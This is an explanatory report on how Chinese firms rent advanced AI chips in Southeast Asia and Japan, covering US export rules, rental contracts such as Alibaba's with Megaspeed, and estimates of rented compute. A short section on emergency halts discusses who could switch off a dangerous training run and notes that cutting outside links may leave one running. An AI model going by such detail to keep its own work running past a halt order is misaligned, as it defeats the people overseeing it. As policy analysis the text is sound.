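# Chinese companies' rented AI computing power abroad, and who could order it switched off

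## What renting AI chips abroad means, and why it was legal

Companies in China can use AI chips in another country over a network, which is called remote access. An engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a server outside Kuala Lumpur, copy data and programs to it, run a job and collect the results, while the chips stay in Malaysia. Remote access matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Companies use these processors, most of them Nvidia's, to build and run artificial intelligence. Chinese developers have rented such chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, and American export law generally allowed this until November 2026.

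AI computing that a Chinese company rents abroad falls under several governments. The chips are American technology, the data center is in a third country (the host state), and the company using the chips has its headquarters in China. If an AI system running there became dangerous, the United States, the host state and China would each have some claim to order it shut down, and each would have to get the order to someone who could turn the machines off.

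### What the chips do

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and has very fast memory beside its arithmetic units so that they spend less time waiting for data. Companies typically put eight such chips in a server and wire the servers together into a cluster.

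Training finds the weights. The cluster has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange their corrections, so a large training run usually takes place in one building or in a few joined by very fast links. Because machines fail, the software regularly saves a copy of the work, called a checkpoint, so that the run can restart from there.

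Running a finished model doesn't change its weights. A small group of chips can hold a complete copy and answer users, and a company can spread copies over many sites. The distinction between training and running a model has blurred, since much training now consists of having the model attempt tasks and adjusting it based on the results. But users still lose a service as soon as its machines stop, while a stopped training run loses only the work done since its last checkpoint. A company that keeps the checkpoint elsewhere can resume training wherever it has enough chips.

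The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, at peak) × (length in bits of the numbers)

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's standard point of comparison, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The TPP of all the chips in a data center can be added together. Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has required licences for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

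Researchers who estimate how much computing power a company has tend to use H100-equivalents instead. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so a thousand A100s equal about 315 H100-equivalents. Both units measure maximum arithmetic speed, not memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a large model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is better for running large models.

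### The parties to a rented cluster

Renting out a cluster usually takes several companies. BIS acknowledged in guidance on a licensing scheme for data centers that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, manage its digital security and use it. Typically, an operator buys the servers, places them in a landlord's hall, and sells time on them to a tenant, which runs its own work. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and each role comes with a different way to switch off the computing.

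| Party | What it controls | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New chips, spare parts, software updates, technical support | Expansion and repair of the cluster, over weeks or months |
| Landlord | Doors, electrical feeds, cooling | All servers in a hall, within minutes |
| Operator | Servers' power controls, internal network, customer accounts | One tenant's servers, within minutes |
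| Tenant | Programs, data, model weights | Its own jobs, from anywhere with a connection |
| Power supplier | The grid connection | The whole site, once backup power runs out |
| Network supplier | Cables and routes to the outside | Contact with users and with the tenant |

Washington has its most direct control over the chip maker, which is the party least able to switch off computing power already in use. The maker can refuse to ship more chips, but Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no kill switch, and a working chip keeps running without its maker's help until something breaks.

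The operator has the most precise off switch. A data-center server normally contains a small separate computer for maintenance, which lets the operator cut the power even when the tenant controls everything that runs on the main processors. But the operator may not know what the tenant is running. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing responded to an enquirer who described providers that could not see what application a customer was running. Such an operator could easily shut off a named customer, but would find it much harder to follow an order to stop one dangerous training run and leave the customer's online shop alone.

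Data centers have batteries and diesel generators to keep running when the grid fails, so cutting off grid power may not stop them immediately. A utility that disconnects a site also disconnects every other tenant in it. Cutting the outside network cables ends a service to the public at once, but it doesn't necessarily stop a training run, because the traffic between the chips stays inside the building. The run would continue with nobody controlling it until it finished or failed.

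### Why the rental needed no licence

American export controls apply to the movement of items. Shipping Nvidia chips to an operator in Malaysia is an export, but the 2022 and 2023 chip rules did not require a licence for Malaysia. The operator then rented computing power to its Chinese customer. That was a service, and BIS had decided long before that its rules did not cover services of this kind.

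BIS (2009) set out the decision in a four-page letter to an enquirer who had asked whether companies selling "grid" and "cloud" computing counted as exporters. The agency reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals would still be an export. The provider also does not become an exporter when a customer sends its results abroad, and it has no duty to ask the customer's nationality. On that reasoning, a Chinese tenant could download a finished model from a rented server without making the operator responsible for an export.

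Two restrictions still applied, though neither covered ordinary commercial training. US persons needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. BIS has also warned, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports, that foreign companies which train AI models for Chinese parties could be added to the Entity List if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled American technology without a licence, and BIS said it might add a company even if no export violation had occurred.

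One passage of the 2009 letter fits today's rentals badly. A licence exception for computers then in force barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines even remotely, so American law already restricted some remote use. BIS held that the bar did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given customer was using. But when a tenant rents a whole AI cluster for months, the operator knows exactly which servers the tenant has. The main finding, that there is no export without a shipment, did not depend on this point, but BIS was considering the facts of 2008 and ended its letter by cautioning that different facts might bring different obligations.

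Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign user of a program on an American server sends in data and gets processed data back, but the program never leaves the server. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software, even when the user was a foreign government body, though it acknowledged that some technology might be transferred.

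Practitioners think the two letters settled the matter. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. BIS may no longer fully agree. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies had used remotely. The lawyers seem to be right, at least about plain rentals. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said the purpose was to bring the treatment of remote access more closely into line with existing controls on physical shipments, which would hardly have been necessary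 if the old rules had covered both.

### Why Chinese companies rented instead of buying

A large Chinese company cannot avoid the US licence requirement by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. Since 17 November 2023, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the American list of states under arms embargo, which includes China. This headquarters rule applies wherever the chips are delivered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider that sets up a data center in another country.

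Under the 2023 rule, BIS (2023) presumed that it would refuse licence applications for shipments to China. It presumed approval for most other destinations that needed a licence, but not for companies with Chinese parents. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS was therefore regulating remote use through conditions on chip sales ten months before it wrote a general rule on the subject.

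For a time it was unclear whether the headquarters rule still stood, because of a larger regulation that never took effect in practice. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

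Exporters were confused because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful class of chips out of its old paragraph and into a new paragraph that applied worldwide. They asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement along with the provisions around it. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) recounts that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026. It found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress.

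On Sunday 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, for every destination outside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), a follow-up published on 17 June, clarified that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips. Hogan Lovells point out that the change of paragraph had one lasting effect. Under the original wording, a seller broke the rule only if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the buyer had a Chinese parent, but the requirement now applies whether the seller knew or not.

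The headquarters rule and the letters of 2009 and 2014 together made renting attractive. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence to buy even one advanced chip, but it could rent the entire stock of a Malaysian-owned operator that, in practice, needed no licence. Whether the arrangement was legal depended almost entirely on who owned the operator, which is why American investigators have taken an interest in the ownership of companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore operator with Chinese customers.

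### Emergency halts and export controls

An emergency halt is a government order to stop specified AI training or operation immediately because of danger. The danger might be a model helping someone attack a power grid, or a training run producing a model that its developers can no longer control. The order must identify the work and reach someone who can shut the machines down, and it succeeds if they stop within minutes or hours. Stopping the machines does not erase the model's weights, so a lasting halt must also deal with copies at other sites.

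Export controls have a different purpose and work much more slowly. They aim to limit what another country's companies and armed forces can do over a period of years, by limiting how many good chips they can accumulate. BIS defended its haste over the first chip controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, but in the same document it gave exporters 30 days before most of the revised rules took effect. The remote access rule applied from the day of publication, but data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

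An export control can also work as intended without affecting chips already in use. In May 2026 guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with its regulations that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they held. The law firm Hogan Lovells interprets this as including chips that had arrived without a valid licence.

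## How Chinese companies rent and run AI chips outside China

Because of the headquarters rule, Chinese companies that want advanced chips abroad have mostly rented them from other companies. The owner may be a large American cloud company or a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Chinese groups also run data centers abroad under their own names, largely for their cloud customers.

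Renting became common among the biggest developers in 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, moved part of the training of their newest models to data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who knew of the deployments, described a steady shift from April 2025, when the US government tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The data centers' operators were not Chinese and kept legal control of the hardware under long leases or usage agreements. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, was an exception because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China.

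### Who owns the chips and who signs the contract

The arrangements differ mainly in who owns the chips, and so in whether anyone needed a US licence before November 2026.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator | What the Chinese group signs | US licence for advanced chips, late 2023 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a US cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company | A cloud contract | None for countries such as Malaysia |
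| Renting from a neocloud | The neocloud or its local subsidiary | The neocloud | A service agreement, often with a large deposit | None for countries such as Malaysia, if the neocloud has no Chinese parent |
| Leasing space for its own servers | The Chinese group's subsidiary | The subsidiary | A lease with a landlord | Required |
| Running an overseas cloud region | The Chinese cloud company, or an operator that rents servers to it | The Chinese cloud company | Contracts with landlords, suppliers and its own customers | Required for chips it buys, but not for chips it rents |

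ByteDance rents computing power from Oracle, an American cloud company. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, estimates that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer and that their largest shared cluster is in Southeast Asia. In its 2024 annual report, Oracle confirmed only part of the relationship, warning investors that losing TikTok as a customer would hurt its revenue. Oracle has to follow US law wherever its servers are, whereas a Malaysian AI cloud company comes under American export rules mainly because its chips are American.

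A neocloud may start with little more than one customer's commitment and rely on that commitment to buy its servers. A Chinese developer that rents from a neocloud often takes a whole cluster for several years, whereas an ordinary cloud customer pays by the hour for a few servers in a data center shared with thousands of others.

Chinese groups commonly sign these contracts through a subsidiary in Singapore or another Asian country, which can pay the deposit, hold the collateral and sue in a local court. If the subsidiary leases empty space, it must bring its own servers and needs a licence for any advanced chips in them. If it leases the servers too, another company owns the chips and the subsidiary receives only a service, so it needs no licence, even for identical machines. That distinction would be harder to defend if the operator gave the tenant the keys to the room, since that would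 look much like delivering the servers.

### Alibaba's contract with Megaspeed

The best-documented rental is between Alibaba and Megaspeed, a neocloud that Alice Huang founded in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Journalists have reconstructed the contract from company registers, customs data, internal Megaspeed documents and people close to the companies.

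Alibaba set up its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore in July 2023. Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba calls its cloud division Cloud Intelligence Group, so Apex probably rents computing power for that division.

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June 2024 it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary, as collateral. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes these facts to Singapore corporate records cited by Bloomberg. The contract does not specify its purpose, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). An unnamed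 person close to Alibaba said Megaspeed was renting AI computing power to Alibaba.

Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. Bloomberg established this from customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, which are independent of both companies' accounts of the deal. The timing strongly suggests that Alibaba's money, or at least its commitment, allowed Megaspeed to start buying.

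Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found in Malaysian corporate records that Speedmatrix had pledged specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. The agreement bears the same date as the payment and was still active on 11 November 2026. This does not contradict Bloomberg's account, because a creditor can take security over both a company's shares and its equipment.

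The pledge gave Alibaba a possible claim on machines it could not have bought without a licence. If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took over servers containing advanced chips, the headquarters rule would probably apply, because the new owner would have a Chinese parent. Apex could instead have the servers sold to a non-Chinese operator and keep the money. If it took over Speedmatrix's shares, the servers would stay where they were, but Speedmatrix would then be Chinese-owned and would need a licence for its next shipment.

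The business grew quickly. Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total overstates what Megaspeed bought or earned. It mixes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a companion list of the largest entries. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed.

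Megaspeed divided the work among its companies in several countries. The Singapore and Malaysian companies had about $300 million of cloud-service agreements with each other. Speedmatrix bought servers from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer, and Megaspeed rented data halls from Malaysian landlords. A May 2025 agreement with one landlord, YTL DC South, covered 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years for $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee. Alibaba's contract and payment were therefore in Singapore, while much of the hardware belonged to a Malaysian company and stood in buildings owned by others.

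A landlord can also end such an arrangement. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, terminated Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site after the US government began investigating Megaspeed. Bridge gave the 68.4 megawatts of power to another cloud company, Zenplayer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, which cites a Bloomberg report.

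### Why the deposits were so large

A neocloud has to pay for servers around the time of delivery, but its tenant pays rent month by month for years, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear. A company founded the year before doesn't have the cash to cover the gap or the track record to borrow it easily. If its main tenant left after six months, it would be stuck with ageing chips and a long lease. Stanciuc explains that neoclouds therefore normally wait for a guaranteed customer before buying from Nvidia, and that the guarantee is usually a deposit.

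Megaspeed's monthly service agreements with Apex in late 2024 were worth about $14 million to $16 million each. By comparison, Megaspeed paid $578 million for one order of 2,362 servers with H100 chips.

In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded two much larger Alibaba deposits, both as amendments to an agreement that runs until March 2028. Dividing them by the number of machines gives an amount close to what Megaspeed paid for similar hardware a few months later:

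| Entry in Megaspeed's records | Amount | Machines | Amount per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 | $3.45 million |
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 | $3.45 million |
| Order from Aivres, July 2025 | $804 million | 249 | $3.23 million |
| The same order with additional components | $940 million | 249 | $3.78 million |

If Apex paid these deposits in full, it supplied roughly the whole purchase price of the hardware. It may not have, because one of the two Reuters articles calls the $1.52 billion entry an order, and one entry may have replaced the other, since both amend the same agreement. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. That figure is consistent with deposits of this size, but it comes from a single unnamed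 source, according to Radar Digital.

Two other entries suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware to match particular customer agreements. The Alibaba transactions listed by Reuters include a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing power, due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 44,820 petaflops is exactly 249 racks, and Speedmatrix had ordered 249 Blackwell modules from Aivres in July 2025. Another agreement among the Alibaba transactions, for $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, and Megaspeed ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres.

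These matches raise the question of whether Alibaba was renting chips or buying them through a front. Culper Research, an investor that had bet against Nvidia's shares, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The deposits fit that allegation quite well. Reuters describes the 2023 rules as an attempt to curb shipments of chips that others acquire on behalf of Chinese companies. A regulator could argue that when an operator buys chips to its tenant's order, with the tenant's money, the tenant is the real buyer.

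However, the deposits were refundable, and Megaspeed recorded a $50 million refund. The agreement with Apex ends in 2028, while Megaspeed's lease with YTL runs for seven years, so Megaspeed would have to find other uses for the space if Alibaba left, a risk that a front company would not normally carry. According to the records, this was a real rental in which the tenant provided most of the finance. It is unclear from them whether BIS would accept it as a rental, because economic control had become largely separate from ownership on paper.

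Both companies deny diverting chips. Megaspeed says its operations comply with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba says Apex has "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and is contesting the decision to put Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Alibaba's denial concerns moving chips to prohibited places or users, so it is compatible with everything above about renting them. The internal documents do not identify the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

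### Rentals by ByteDance, INF Tech and Tencent

ByteDance planned a similar arrangement in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, involving about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters reported the plan on 12 March 2026, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and Nvidia considered the arrangement legal as long as the cluster was built in compliance with US export controls.

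According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went ahead, and Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware. Aolani would have to expand its stock about 25-fold, which a company of that size could hardly do without money or a very firm commitment from its customer. The financing therefore probably resembles Megaspeed's. ByteDance was also discussing chip capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

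INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, has rented on a smaller scale. It gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips run by a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the 32 racks of chips for around $100 million after finding a customer. That is about $3.1 million a rack, close to the price of a module in Megaspeed's records, which supports the interpretation that those modules are full racks.

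The chips INF Tech used were in Indosat's servers in Indonesia, and the company worked on them over a network. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly describes them as having made their way to China. The press has documented this supply chain better than most, but the public account still relies on the Wall Street Journal's investigation and its sources, not on a filing by INF Tech.

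The Financial Times reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka owned by Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved into AI computing. Japan is a close American ally with its own large chip industry, so Chinese demand for rented computing extends to countries with a substantial stake in US export policy.

Aivres, a supplier in California, supplied or was due to supply the hardware for three separate companies in different countries: Megaspeed, Aolani and Indosat. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington put on the Entity List in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia has since said it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it. But a chip maker's refusal to sell may not stop a determined buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June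 2025, and a month later Speedmatrix recorded its $804 million order from Aivres. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered those machines.

### The overseas regions of Chinese cloud companies

An overseas cloud region is a group of data centers abroad from which a cloud company serves customers. A bank in Jakarta might choose a nearby region so its website loads quickly and its records stay in the country. It can rent a server and run its own programs, or it can send text to a model that the cloud company runs and pay by the amount of text. In the second case, the bank doesn't choose the chip and may not know which kind processed its request.

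Alibaba Cloud has had its international headquarters in Singapore since 2015. In July 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced new data centers in Malaysia and the Philippines to meet demand for AI and cloud services. It also opened an AI center in Singapore designed to support more than 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers. It gave examples of companies in Asia and the Middle East that were using its Qwen models. The company was clearly seeking foreign customers as well as computing power for itself.

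By 2025, Tencent Cloud also had data centers in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States. Huawei Cloud covered more developing countries, with data centers in Thailand, Indonesia, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and several Latin American states. ByteDance sells cloud and AI services to foreign businesses under the name BytePlus, but the computing operation that runs TikTok is much larger.

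US rules have affected which chips such regions can hold. Until the headquarters rule, Alibaba could send A100s to its own data centers in Singapore without a licence. After that, a Chinese cloud company could keep the advanced chips it had already bought and add weaker ones below the licensing threshold, but it had to rent newer advanced chips or get a licence for them. This probably explains the Apex contract, under which Alibaba's cloud division could use machines from Megaspeed in Malaysia without Alibaba buying them.

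A Chinese company can use chips rented abroad to train its own models, run finished models for users of its apps, or sell computing capacity to other businesses. ByteDance intended to use its Malaysian cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from its customers around the world. The Financial Times' sources said parts of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models took place on offshore clusters.

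The companies do not publish how they divide their foreign capacity between these uses, and the division could change from week to week. A cluster with fast links between its chips can train a model and, when the run ends, be split into groups that answer users' questions. Megaspeed appears to have one dominant tenant. *MegaSpeed*, a short entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in SemiAnalysis's ratings of cloud companies, names Alibaba as its primary customer. The three could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service for testing, which would probably have been easier if the company sold widely to local businesses. But Alibaba could have resold the capacity through its own cloud, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's infrastructure helped Alibaba expand its AI services. It is not known how much of the capacity was used for training or how much reached Malaysian or Indonesian customers.

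### Chinese-made chips outside China

American restrictions on Nvidia chips would matter less if Chinese companies could fill their foreign data centers with Chinese chips, but there is little sign that they have done so on a large scale. Alibaba's most powerful public offering based on its own chips, a unit of 64 linked M890 processors, went on sale in August 2026 only in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*.

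TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026) reported that Alibaba designed the unit to run models with up to 10 trillion parameters (individual weights), and that it was already running Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max for users. Chinese companies have increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but they still prefer Nvidia for training because its software is more mature and engineers need less time to spread a large training run over its chips.

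Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips, is the company most likely to install Chinese chips abroad. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for 3,000 Ascend processors in Malaysia by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country. Earlier that month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned companies that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A country that allowed Ascend chips therefore risked a dispute with the US, even if no American company had sold it anything. China also had too few Ascend chips to meet its own demand.

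### Rental, smuggling and the accusation against Moonshot

Smuggling means moving a restricted chip into China without a licence, usually by lying to the seller about where it will go or who will use it. Using a chip remotely, as when someone in Hangzhou uses one that stays in Malaysia, is not smuggling. Some companies hide their Chinese ownership to buy chips for a data center abroad, which can look like either smuggling or remote use. These chips never enter China, but the purchase breaks the headquarters rule.

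In the summer of 2026, BIS's enforcement staff reviewed Chinese access to Nvidia chips and compiled two lists of countries, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). One list covered countries with black markets that moved chips into China, and the other covered countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote access was still legal at the time. A country could appear on both lists, and the same operator could rent out some chips lawfully while selling others to smugglers.

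The review followed an accusation against the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then published a post accusing Moonshot of both illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc notes that the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

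Remote use was not in itself illegal, so that part of the accusation depends on how the Thai party got the chips, such as whether it lied to a supplier or bought them for Moonshot while concealing who controlled them. The public evidence against Moonshot includes no named operator, purchase record or customs entry, so it is much weaker than the evidence that Alibaba rented from Megaspeed.

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported stronger evidence of restricted chips inside China. It found that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Renting chips abroad cannot explain this, since the chips were in Shanghai and the US government had not allowed Blackwell sales to China. But Huang's link to the data center does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed's clusters in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed says she left the company in August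 2025.

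## How much foreign computing power Chinese companies use

Chinese companies were probably renting foreign computing power equal to about a million H100 chips in 2026, or between a fifth and a half of all the AI computing power available to them. Nobody has measured the total, and the published estimates rely on press reports. More than half of the total may come from one cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share in Southeast Asia.

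### The lowest and highest figures

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range, from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure covers rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure is roughly all the world's rentable computing power, except what the leading American AI developers already use.

King calculates the upper figure by subtraction. Chip companies sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. The leading American developers use about 5 million, which leaves 11 million. King then sorts through a remaining group of Nvidia's customers and arrives at about 9 million.

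Chinese companies could reach that number only by outbidding every other cloud customer. Even then, some of the chips might not be for rent, because the largest cloud companies also use them for their own AI research. Epoch AI can't tell which use is bigger. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate.

But 670,000 isn't a strict minimum either. Reports of this kind mix running clusters with planned ones, while unreported rentals would raise the total. The deals with published sizes show how uneven the evidence is. Nvidia's B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s because it performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The newer B300 is about as fast as the B200 on that measure.

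| Tenant and operator | Host state | Published size | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Oracle | Southeast Asia, probably Malaysia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 250,000 × 2.5 = 625,000 |
| ByteDance, Aolani (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed (one agreement) | Probably Malaysia | 44,820 petaflops | 44,820 ÷ 0.99 = about 45,000 |
| Tencent, a Japanese cloud company | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 15,000 × 2.5 = 37,500 |
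| INF Tech, Indosat | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 2,300 × 2.5 = 5,750 |

The Megaspeed line divides by 0.99 because an H100 performs 0.99 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the size of Tencent's deal and its price, $1.2 billion. The five entries add up to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The Oracle cluster makes up 78% of that, so a 30% error in its figure would change the total more than leaving out the other four deals.

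Even the smaller rental deals are large compared with what a Chinese company is allowed to buy. King notes that US licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 H200 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani would alone provide more computing power than that.

### The cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in the SemiAnalysis report *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, forecast that the largest cluster would use 600 to 700 megawatts of electricity within a year and possibly 2,000 megawatts by 2028. Citing SemiAnalysis, the researcher Erich Grunewald estimated that the cluster's computing power would be equivalent to perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by the summer of 2026.

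Grunewald's figure for the cluster, 625,000 H100-equivalents after conversion, looks reasonable in a rough comparison with a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite and drone pictures, the size of the cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that the campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents and supplies 473 megawatts to its computers, or about 1,235 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the cluster's 600 to 700 megawatts would support 740,000 to 860,000. The first two buildings on the campus, which opened by the end of 2024, hold only 680 per megawatt, and at that density the cluster would hold 410,000 to 480,000. Grunewald's figure falls between these two ranges.

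The Johor campus may be part of the same cluster. Its developer, DayOne, had ByteDance as its largest customer and Oracle as its second largest in mid-2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. But Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. ByteDance is renting the chips if Oracle owns them, but any chips in servers that ByteDance installed there itself are not rentals.

Grunewald also forecast how much computing power China would acquire during 2026, excluding rentals because a tenant doesn't own the chips. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 375,000 to 1.5 million. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle would equal more than three quarters of everything China was likely to buy, make or smuggle that year. Legally imported H200s made up about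 60% of the forecast. Without them, the central estimate falls to 320,000 H100-equivalents, about half the size of ByteDance's cluster.

### Estimates of about a million

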